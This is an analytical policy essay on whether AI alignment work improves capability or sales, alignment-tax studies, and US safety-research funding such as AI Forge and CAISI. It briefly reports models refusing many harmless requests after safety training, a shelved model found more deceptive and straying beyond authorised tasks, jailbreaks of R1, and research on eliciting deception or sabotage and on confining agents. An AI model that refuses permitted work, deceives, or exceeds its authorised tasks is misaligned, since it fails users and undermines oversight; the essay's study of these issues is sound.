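A reason has to be true even if it is secondary. Rosenblatt's claim about China's $8.2 billion fund is not true, whatever his motives were. Advocates who promise that alignment will make models more capable or easier to sell need evidence that it will.

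## Does safety research make AI more capable or easier to sell?

The best evidence that alignment can make AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as alignment work and is now standard in commercial chatbots. OpenAI's alignment team showed the technique's commercial value in 2022 by applying it to GPT-3. That model was trained to continue text from the internet and often failed to do what users asked. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more ideas for stories instead of a story.

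Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The team trained GPT-3 further to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

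The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

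InstructGPT also had an alignment tax. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

Whether the alignment tax was negative overall depends on what counts as performance. The contractors liked InstructGPT largely because it did what they asked, which was also part of how the team defined alignment, so the measures of usefulness and alignment partly overlapped. The kind of safety governments worry about improved much less. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

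### AE Studio's ten examples

In his February 2025 article, Rosenblatt listed ten more recent papers as examples of alignment bringing a competitive advantage. A few good examples would be enough to refute the idea that safety always requires some sacrifice. Three of the ten support him, three describe ways to limit a loss or balance competing goals, and four are about making models more capable and have little to do with alignment.

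*Aligner* (2024), the best of the supporting papers, presents a small model that corrects other models' answers. Across 11 models, the corrector improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. With models that already had safety training, it mostly helped by replacing overcautious answers with useful ones.

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) worked on systems that look up documents before answering. They had an OpenAI model compare pairs of answers, giving most weight to completeness and avoiding invented facts, and used 35,000 of its choices for training. They report notable improvements. This is a fair example of safety research that also has commercial value, because an answer with fewer invented facts is both safer and a better product.

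*Shepherd* (2023) is a weaker example. It presents a 7-billion-parameter model that criticises other models' answers. Human judges rated its criticism on par with ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred it. Rosenblatt overstates this result, writing that both significantly preferred its criticism to that of much larger models.

The next three papers don't show a gain in capability:

- *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a pronounced tax on a model with 3 billion parameters. The best remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after the alignment training, which preserved more of its old abilities. The model still lost something.
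- Mukherjee (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, trained a range of models that balance goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour differently. Rosenblatt writes that this avoids "sacrificing one for another". But the aim was to cover the Pareto front, which is by definition the set of options where improving on one goal means giving up some of another.
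- Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, changed a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations. Their method steered better on average than three others, but all four damaged the model's general abilities when the researchers pushed hard.

The last four papers are about getting more correct answers from models. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models to criticise flawed solutions, which improved their mathematics scores by 4% to 10% over ordinary training. *Step-KTO* (2025) rewards each correct step in a mathematical argument. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) improves planning, such as arranging a trip, by having a model refine many candidate plans. *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2025) has models check their own reasoning, but the gain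 in accuracy is doubtful because it vanished when the researchers had the model answer 20 times and took the most common answer.

These four papers don't support the claim because a model that deceives its users can also get better at mathematics. If every method that produces more correct answers counts as alignment, then alignment improves capability by definition, and an official learns nothing about which research to fund. A company with no interest in safety would still want a model that plans trips well, and would pay for that work with its own money. Rosenblatt suggests that checking each step also makes a model's reasoning easier to interpret. That would be an alignment benefit if the written steps reflected how the model reached its answer, but a higher mathematics score doesn't show that they do.

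### What safety training does to other abilities

Other researchers have measured the tax directly, though they define it differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a simple subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The tax is the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training, so it is negative if the score rises. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count any gain as zero, so their tax can't be negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to whether there is a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a trade-off.

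Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the biggest losses in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, a model that reasons step by step, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set of examples contained short, direct refusals and the other long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead compares weak and strong alignment in two smaller models.

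Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the loss altogether. At each step of training, they calculate one change to the model's parameters that would make it safer (*s*) and another that would make it reason better (*r*). The two changes conflict if their inner product, *s·r*, is negative. In that case, the researchers remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

new *s* = *s* − (*s·r* / *r·r*) × *r*

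Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a safety change of (3, −2) and a reasoning change of (0, 1). The formula turns the safety change into (3, 0), which removes the part that would have harmed reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Model and training | General ability, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | Mathematics and science: 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% |
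| s1.1-32B, long reasoning | Mathematics and science: 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stronger alignment | School mathematics: 82.2 → 65.5 | Truthfulness: 56.4 → 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stronger alignment | School mathematics: 57.0 → 54.7 | Truthfulness: 54.3 → 61.1 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, conflicts removed | Five general tests: 45.9 → 47.4 | Average safety score: 31.0 → 82.7 |
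| 7B reasoning model, conflicts removed | Five general tests: 65.5 → 64.8 | Average safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 |

Training on short refusals left s1.1-32B worse at mathematics and science than the ordinary model its developers had started from, which scored 40.8. But the method was crude, because the researchers added the safety training at the end and included no mathematics to maintain the model's skill. They also defined harm broadly, counting, for example, a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as harmful.

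The results also vary a lot between models. Stronger alignment lowered Qwen's mathematics score by about 17 points but Llama's by only about 2. When Huang and colleagues used the long reasoning examples on another model, LIMO32B, it lost 8 points on the science test and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Sun and colleagues describe their method as effectively eliminating the tax, and on general ability it comes close. The 1.5B model's gain is too small to mean much, since nearly half of it comes from one extra correct answer on a 30-question mathematics test. The 7B model lost less than a point. But tests of general ability don't measure overcaution, and in tests that do, the 7B model refused 47.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.7% before. The researchers trained another version on harmless requests as well, which cut the refusals to 22.3% but made the model slightly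 less safe. The test questions are meant to look dangerous, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest, but a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process might still be refused.

Other approaches also seem to preserve most of a model's abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial text to a model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. Safety training can therefore weaken a model greatly if done crudely, but only slightly if done carefully. Clear gains in ability come mostly from training models to be helpful and accurate, and there is much less evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests improves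 its other abilities.

Interpretability has a shorter record. Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and Goodfire's work on predicting Alzheimer's disease both produced new knowledge, but they don't show that anyone sold more AI as a result. Steering is closer to a product feature. Soo and colleagues scored each steering method from 0 to 1 on whether the model behaved as intended and still made sense. Their method scored 0.47 on a model with 2 billion parameters, where the next best scored 0.37, but its lead shrank to 0.40 against 0.35 on a model with 9 billion. Gentle steering barely changed the smaller model's scores on general knowledge, so a developer could probably use it to adjust a chatbot's tone. Strong steering eventually reduced those scores to almost nothing.

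### What buyers choose

There is less evidence about buyers than about models. The contractors who preferred InstructGPT weren't spending their own money. DeepSeek's R1 is a counterexample to the idea that safer models win customers. DeepSeek's chatbot topped the download rankings, even though automated attacks got past R1's safety training every time in a test cited by Huang and colleagues.

Buyers have a good reason to pay for a model that invents fewer facts or doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a terrorist, because the victims would probably be other people. Someone who uses a free app for help with an essay, for example, loses nothing if a stranger can misuse the same model. Market demand may therefore encourage work on reliability while doing little for the research that matters most to public safety.

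Large organisations are more cautious. The US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations, which suggests that unreliability can reduce sales across the whole industry, but the advice is not evidence that the most reliable company wins sales from its competitors. Showing that would require comparing models with similar prices and abilities.

In September 2026, poor alignment kept a model from reaching customers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's explanation in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements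 are slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Critics of safety work can point out that OpenAI's standards delayed it by roughly a month. Supporters can reply that better alignment research might have let GPT-6.1 pass the tests and go on sale in time. Both claims can be true, because a stricter standard delays a model that fails it and better research helps a model pass. The case suggests that alignment research can be very valuable to a company that has already decided to enforce a standard. It doesn't show whether customers would have rejected GPT-6.1.

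### Is the cost large enough to matter?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks safety rules cost too little to decide the race with China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he reasons as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, have estimated budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. A large AI company might have to spend $25 million to do the same work.
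2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%.
3. People at AI companies told him that staffing, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for future demands, such as outside audits.
4. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% increase in costs would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

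Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in computing is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in costs would shorten that lead by three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more, since he thinks it could cut the American advantage to about twofold. He isn't sure that safety rules would slow the United States down, because some of them make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

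This estimate covers rules about testing and disclosure and excludes any loss of performance from safety training. A company that trained its model on the short refusals from Huang and colleagues would lose much more than 2%, but a sensible company wouldn't release that model.

Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that the main drawback of rules is lost speed. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view it slows the company down by much more than 2.5%. He doesn't measure the slowdown, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify it.

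OpenAI's month-long delay supports Krishnan on this point. It is at least five times as long as the three to six days that follow from Alexander's figures. A month is short compared with a lead of one or two years, but in April 2026 DeepSeek said its new model was only three to six months behind the leaders, and a month is between a sixth and a third of that gap. But OpenAI chose its own standards, so the delay doesn't show that a law would have the same effect.

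Krishnan also thinks that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, which companies might call "product". Customers want a model that doesn't flatter them or invent facts. He finds Chinese chatbots less pleasant to use than Western ones, and the gap is wider than he would expect from the quality of the underlying models. He attributes this to the extra training that Western companies do. This is only his impression, but alignment techniques could plausibly win customers this way.

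In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition is already improving alignment across the industry because pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that draws other models into long, realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception or sabotage. A separate model then scores the results. He reports that misaligned behaviour fell substantially over 2025 in Anthropic's models, and that Google and OpenAI also made progress.

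Elon Musk's company xAI is a problem for Rinehart's theory. It faced the same competition as the others, yet Rinehart himself calls it "a different story altogether". Companies also had other reasons to improve, including fear of accidents and the convictions of their staff. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, values Petri partly because it gives developers a score to improve, so Amodei's warning about models that learn to produce good readings applies here too. Rinehart admits that the trend may not hold for more capable models, and GPT-6.1 failed OpenAI's tests five months later. If he is right about the incentives, governments have less reason to pay for this work. However, part of the official case for AI Forge is that the research it funds lacks a commercial payoff.

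### An advantage for a company or for a country

If alignment does help a company, its country gains an advantage only until foreign competitors catch up, and published methods spread quickly. Ouyang and colleagues described their training process in enough detail for other companies to follow. Even Rosenblatt, who wanted American funding to give America an advantage, relied partly on foreign research. Aligner came from Peking University, and the steering method came mostly from researchers at institutions in Singapore.

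The work by Sun and colleagues shows methods moving in both directions between China and the United States. The researchers, mostly at Zhejiang University and Chinese companies including Alibaba, used an American model, GPT-4o, to grade answers during training. They also applied their method to the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1, using 1,024 Chinese-made processors. They published the method, so American companies can use a safety technique that the Chinese government helped fund. Alexander believes that most advances in either country soon reach the other through diffusion or theft.

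Some advantages last longer. A company can keep its methods secret, and it may have customer data, experienced staff and a reputation that competitors can't copy from a paper. But secret methods don't help other companies in the same country either. If researchers published the kind of publicly funded work CNAS wanted, it would reach those companies, but it would reach Chinese companies too.

### How to measure the advantage

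An AI company could answer most of these questions with an experiment:

1. Start with one model and make two versions on the same budget. Train one only to be useful, and give the other the alignment training as well. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with a model that had no such training at all, so it couldn't separate the effect of avoiding harm from the effect of following instructions.
2. Test both versions for general ability, harmful behaviour and refusals of harmless requests. Repeat the training several times, and use enough questions that one lucky answer can't change the result.
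3. Offer the versions to similar customers at the same price, without saying which is which, and see how many keep paying. Then raise the price of the aligned version until customers leave it at the same rate as the other. The difference in price is what alignment is worth to them.
4. Publish the method and record how long foreign competitors take to match the result.

The company would have to limit the less safe version to customers who couldn't do much harm with it, such as firms sorting their own invoices. That would leave out some of the buyers who care most about safety, including hospitals and armed forces, so the experiment might underestimate what they would pay.

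The second step would show whether the alignment tax is negative, and the third whether customers will pay more for alignment. A government that wants a national advantage also needs the fourth, which would show how quickly foreign companies could catch up. If customers would pay 5% more and foreign companies needed two years to catch up, public funding might buy a worthwhile lead. If they needed only three months, the country would get better AI but hardly any lead.

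## Did the argument win money?

The competitiveness argument probably won some money, but not much. In July 2025 the White House recommended a research programme much like the one several advocates had asked for, and AI Forge opened eleven months later. The awards are small, and federal agencies had been paying for related research for years before anyone wrote to the White House with an argument about dominance.

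### From the comments to the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan deals with interpretability, control and robustness in less than a page. Officials began by conceding that even experts often can't explain why a language model gives a particular answer, so its behaviour is hard to predict. They then argued that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. They made three recommendations:

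1. DARPA should lead a programme on the three subjects, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
2. The next national plan for AI research should make the same subjects a priority.
3. Agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

Several of these ideas resemble requests from the first half of 2025, though others disappeared.

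| Request | Closest recommendation in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues: interpretability funding from DARPA and NSF, among others | A DARPA-led programme with NSF and CAISI |
| Bau and colleagues: a NIST working group on interpretability and control standards | No working group, but CAISI, which is part of NIST, joins the programme |
| Bau and colleagues: computing power reserved for interpretability | Better access to computing for academics in general |
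| IFP: prizes and purchase commitments for interpretability | No prizes; a hackathon |
| CNAS: high-risk projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability | The DARPA-led programme, with control added |
| Federation of American Scientists: interpretability as a priority in the national research plan | The same, with control and robustness added |
| Federation of American Scientists: preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing | None; the plan's main test for buying language models is freedom from "ideological bias" |
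| Rosenblatt: DARPA-style funding for neglected alignment ideas | The DARPA-led programme, though the passage doesn't mention alignment |

The reasoning matches less closely than the requests do. Bau and colleagues had argued that interpretability would uncover new knowledge and help an open American industry beat a closed one. In this passage, officials used neither argument and didn't mention foreign customers or China. They used CNAS's version of the adoption argument, in which the buyer is the government itself. The advocates who wrote about military and public-sector use are therefore the most likely to have influenced the passage.

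### Six months from workshop to launch

In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of research problems. Its report for applicants, *AI Forge*, draws on that workshop, on the Action Plan and on conversations with the plan's authors. DARPA published the report in June, along with a request for universities to describe what they could contribute. The nearly 130 responses show only that universities want research money, though DARPA took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand".

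A non-profit called Riverside Research runs the competition. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that operates the programme's website, it works as follows:

1. A university joins the forum and submits one five-page proposal on one of the published problems.
2. A governing council chooses some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each university.
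4. Each team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates the results to the council.

By late August the first round had closed to applicants and 129 institutions had joined, but the site listed no active projects. In the autumn the organisers published problems for a second round and added a fourth subject, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule. In late November, ten months after the workshop and sixteen after the Action Plan, the site's front page still showed no awards. AI companies had released several generations of models in the meantime, although the programme wasn't unusually slow for a new federal one.

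### Would the government have paid anyway?

The best evidence that the argument mattered is that interpretability and AI control were missing from the White House's first request for comments in February 2025 but appeared in the president's plan in July. Vance had just mocked AI safety in Paris when the request came out. Advocates were making the argument during those months and may have persuaded officials to include the terms, or officials may have come to the idea themselves.

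The similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks. The closest match in the table is the Federation of American Scientists' request about the national research plan, but the Federation published its memo in June 2025, only a few weeks before the Action Plan, when officials had probably written much of the Action Plan already. Both documents may have drawn on the same ideas, since people in this small field read and cite each other. The choice of agencies doesn't prove much either, because DARPA is the obvious American agency to fund risky computer science for defence, and NSF is the usual funder of university computer science.

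The passage may also have come from the staff. Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan, had written regularly about AI policy before he joined the White House science office in April 2025. An official who already knew the field could have added the passage without relying on any of the 10,068 comments.

The government had also been worrying about these problems for years:

- *2017 to 2021:* DARPA ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which paid teams to build systems that could give users reasons for their decisions.
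- *2019:* The first Trump administration's national plan for AI research included explainability, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The Obama administration had used almost the same list in 2016.
- *2021:* The National Security Commission on AI, whose warning about unpredictable systems the Federation of American Scientists later repeated, recommended more research on making AI robust and understandable.
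- *2023:* The Biden administration's update of the research plan kept safety and security as one of its main strategies.

DARPA also had programmes on two related subjects. One, which began around 2020, developed defences against attempts to deceive AI systems. Artificial Intelligence Quantified, which the agency announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what AI can do. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the software company won a $3.7 million contract under that programme to develop and run tests. This one contract, in a programme that did not result from the 2025 consultation, is worth more than twice the most that one university could get in AI Forge's first round.

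DARPA would very probably have kept funding explainability and robustness in some form without the argument. AI control is a newer federal priority, and the arrangement that brings universities, leading AI companies and three agencies into one programme is also newer. The argument may also have protected this research from an administration hostile to the word "safety", whose officials could have cut it along with other work they associated with Biden. That would be an achievement even if the argument added no money. But nobody has published drafts of the plan or an account of how officials chose the passage, so it's impossible to say how much the comments contributed.

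### What AI Forge can pay for

When DARPA asked universities for ideas in June, it expected to fund several projects a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more each, with each lasting up to a year. The organisers then capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million, including university overheads. The cap excludes cloud computing and access to AI models, which teams request separately.

At an overhead rate of 50%, a university with the maximum award would have $1 million for the research itself. That might pay about ten graduate students and junior researchers for a year. That year of funding wouldn't cover a whole doctorate, which usually takes at least five years.

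DARPA and NSF have not announced a total budget. Five projects a year at the maximum of $1.5 million each would cost $7.5 million, and ten would cost $15 million, plus computing. Even $15 million is less than 0.5% of DARPA's annual budget of roughly $4 billion. If all 129 institutions applied and the council chose five, about 4% would succeed.

In 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, an initiative that funds independent teams of scientists and engineers outside traditional institutions. That averages $150 million a year, ten times the cost of ten AI Forge projects. The first topics include the physical limits of computation and the link between biological sequences and their functions. None of this is AI safety research, though some of it may use AI.

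The two programmes have people in common. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate responsible for X-Labs, also spoke for NSF at the launch of AI Forge. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, helped set up the organisation that became CAISI. In an interview in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Russell said he wanted to bet on teams rather than projects. Each X-Lab gets about nine months to plan and make early technical progress, while an AI Forge team has about twelve months to finish its work.

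The British government's Alignment Project had the equivalent of about $36 million by February 2026, including OpenAI's contribution. Private donors in the United States have also spent more than AI Forge is likely to. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals, enough for 26 AI Forge projects at the first round's maximum. The foundation's main concern was catastrophic risk, so the argument about danger had already raised more money from one donor than DARPA has visibly provided in response to the argument about leadership.

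A fairer comparison would include what AI companies contribute. The government promises AI Forge researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models", which could be worth more than the cash to a university that can't afford them. A team that needs to run thousands of experiments on a leading model might otherwise spend its whole grant on computing. But the organisers have set no fixed allowance for each project, so the value of this access is unknown.

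### CAISI's ten million dollars

CAISI is a better test of whether the argument raises money over time, because Congress decides its funding every year. In March 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million. For 2026, after a year of arguments that its work would help America lead, Congress set the same limit.

Advocates tried again in April 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including IFP and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the House Appropriations Committee for more money for NIST, without specifying an amount. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), they called NIST's work on AI interpretability, testing and security "critically important to maintaining the United States' edge". They promised benefits to American competitiveness and public trust, and mentioned protecting the public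 from harm only briefly.

The administration used the same reasoning in its own budget request that month. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), it proposed raising CAISI's budget to $27 million, partly to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million of the increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign AI systems for abilities, weaknesses and threats. Another $5 million would fund publishing evaluations of leading models and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The increase would therefore fund testing, which most companies and think tanks had requested, rather than research into how models work.

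The same request would have cut quantum research and measurement at NIST by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, while adding $17 million for AI. NIST as a whole would have lost more than half its budget, though much of that loss came from the end of one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Without those, the cut is about 28%. Being associated with AI leadership helped an office do better than others at NIST.

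In June the Science Committee also unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year until 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill only authorises spending, and a different committee has to provide the money.

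That money had not arrived by November. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre still had $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running the centre part-time. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

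Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, though NIST is still inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some people argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, while critics worry that the White House might alter or mute its findings, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. An office that justifies its budget by promising to help American companies dominate the market will find it hard to publish bad news about them.

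### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

Losses elsewhere could offset any gain universities make from AI Forge. NSF had $8.75 billion for 2026, and the administration asked for $3.96 billion for 2027, a cut of 55%. The House Science Committee reported that NSF estimated the share of proposals it could fund would fall from 18% to 7%. Planned spending on AI, one of the foundation's priorities, would also have fallen, to $655 million. In April the president dismissed all 22 members of the board that governs NSF.

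The House proposed a smaller cut of 20%, to $7 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). This would still remove $1.75 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of ten AI Forge projects.

Much of this money has nothing to do with AI safety, so the cuts don't offset AI Forge dollar for dollar. But a professor who studies interpretability usually depends on several sources of funding. Ordinary NSF grants often last three years or more and let researchers choose their own questions. A professor who wins a one-year AI Forge award but loses a three-year grant may end up with a smaller laboratory. The argument for American leadership evidently persuaded officials to favour a few subjects, but not to protect the universities where people study them.

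### Public money for work that doesn't pay

DARPA's report justifies public funding on the grounds that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff." This is hard to reconcile with the promise that safety research will make American AI sell. Some investors do expect interpretability to make money. Goodfire, McGrath's company, raised $50 million in April 2025, more than AI Forge would spend in three years if it funded ten projects a year at the first round's maximum.

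DARPA reconciles the two claims with the word "immediate". A method might take ten years to become a product, or might be useful to an air force before it is useful to a bank. DARPA wants early public research to reduce the risk so that companies will invest afterwards. Its hypothesis is that this will speed up adoption. The defence uses it has in mind also involve demands that a commercial chatbot doesn't normally face, such as keeping information at different levels of secrecy separate, or acting faster than a person can check when lives are at risk.

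This is a sensible case for public money, but it rests on the needs of the armed forces and would hold even if American AI won no more customers abroad. The government funded the research on the grounds that the market wouldn't, and an advocate who claims that AI Forge proves the commercial argument worked would have to explain why.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA has funded AI in response to a foreign rival before. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Japanese companies were already taking markets from American makers of cars and memory chips, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of American AI research, co-wrote a book warning that the United States could lose computing as well.

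In October 1983 DARPA presented its answer, the Strategic Computing Initiative, and planned to spend $600 million on it over five years, or about $120 million a year (well over $300 million in today's money). The agency proposed to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together and to demonstrate their value in three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These applications were easier to explain to Congress than basic research would have been.

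They also made its shortcomings easy to see. In 1985 the driverless vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at a walking pace. It became faster over the next two years, but it still had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and was far from ready for a battlefield. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI researchers had promised too much and cut their funding sharply. The agency ended the vehicle project soon afterwards and shifted its attention to high-performance computing. By 1993 it had spent about $1 billion on the initiative. Japan's project had ended the year before without producing the machines that had alarmed the Americans.

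The money supported useful work, including parallel computers and some of the early research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, which companies drew on decades later. Planning software from the same period helped the US military move people and equipment during the 1991 Gulf War. But these benefits came too late to support the researchers whose projects DARPA cancelled in the late 1980s.

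Strategic Computing shows that fear of a rival can raise far more money than AI Forge has so far. It also suggests that the money lasts about as long as officials believe in both the rival and the promised applications. Belief in the rival is probably safer now, because companies around the world already use Chinese AI models, whereas Fifth Generation computers never became a serious commercial threat. Belief in the applications is more fragile, because AI Forge teams must demonstrate results after 12 months, and nobody knows whether interpretability can produce anything a commander would use by then. If several rounds of demonstrations disappoint, a future official could conclude, as Schwartz did, that the researchers had oversold their field.

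DARPA funding is usually temporary, even when the research succeeds. Its programmes generally last a few years, after which another agency or a company is supposed to take over. NSF could take over AI Forge, but it would need the budget to do so.

### What it bought Anthropic

An AI company that talks about national leadership might hope that officials will trust it and listen to it, as well as fund it. This seemed to be happening for Anthropic in July 2025, when the Action Plan included several of its recommendations and the Department of Defense gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Its competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar contracts, so Anthropic's reputation for safety may have had little to do with winning the contract.

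The relationship broke down in February 2026. The department, by then calling itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. It also refused to allow weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, partly because it thought current models weren't reliable enough. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March, and the litigation continued into the summer.

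The company had done most of what the competitiveness argument recommends. It had supported chip controls against China, offered its models to the armed forces and praised the president's plan. None of this protected the company when it set limits on how a military customer could use its product. A court ruling on whether the department's label is lawful can't make officials want the company's advice.

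The quarrel was arguably about a contract rather than research funding. AI Forge went ahead in June, four months after the president turned against Anthropic, on subjects the company had praised. Both decisions are consistent with what officials wrote in the Action Plan. They wanted AI that the armed forces could predict and direct, and they were willing to pay for research to get it. Anthropic's limits would have left part of that control with the company.

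## Does the funder's purpose change what is studied?

Researchers who take money from the armed forces might neglect problems that matter more to everyone else. *Distortion* here means the difference between what researchers study with a funder's money and what they would study if the money came with no conditions.

The university team that wanted $3 million for a backdoor detector planned the same experiments for every funder and changed only the first page of its application, so the funder's purpose did not distort the research. Suppose a defence agency then asked the team to test the detector only on triggers that a foreign spy might plant. If the team would otherwise have tested hospital models too, the agency's request would distort the research by excluding those tests.

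Distortion is hard to observe because nobody sees what a team would have done with unrestricted money. Comparing funded teams with unfunded ones is misleading, since funders choose people who already share their interests. Proposals are a poor guide too, because applicants describe their work in terms they think the funder will like. Distortion can also be good for science if it moves people to an important problem they had overlooked.

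DARPA is open about wanting to influence what others study. In its guide for AI Forge applicants, it hopes that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards abilities needed for national security.

### The fifteen AI Forge challenges

DARPA gave universities fifteen research problems in June 2026, five for each of the programme's three subjects, and plans to revise them every six months.

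- *Interpretability:* find the internal causes of a model's behaviour; trace failures that emerge over a long series of actions, without seeing inside the model; generate explanations automatically and check that they are true; work out why an AI agent took a particular series of actions; and judge AI systems that do science better than human experts can.
- *AI control:* build models that recognise when they are unsure and ask for help; record where every part of an AI system came from; confine agents so that they can do only what they are supposed to; correct an agent while it is working; and design tests that predict how it will perform in real use.
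- *Adversarial robustness:* withstand corrupted training data; defend against attackers who learn from each attempt; keep a group of agents working when an enemy has taken over one of them; protect models that go on learning after deployment; and measure robustness well enough to support decisions about deployment.

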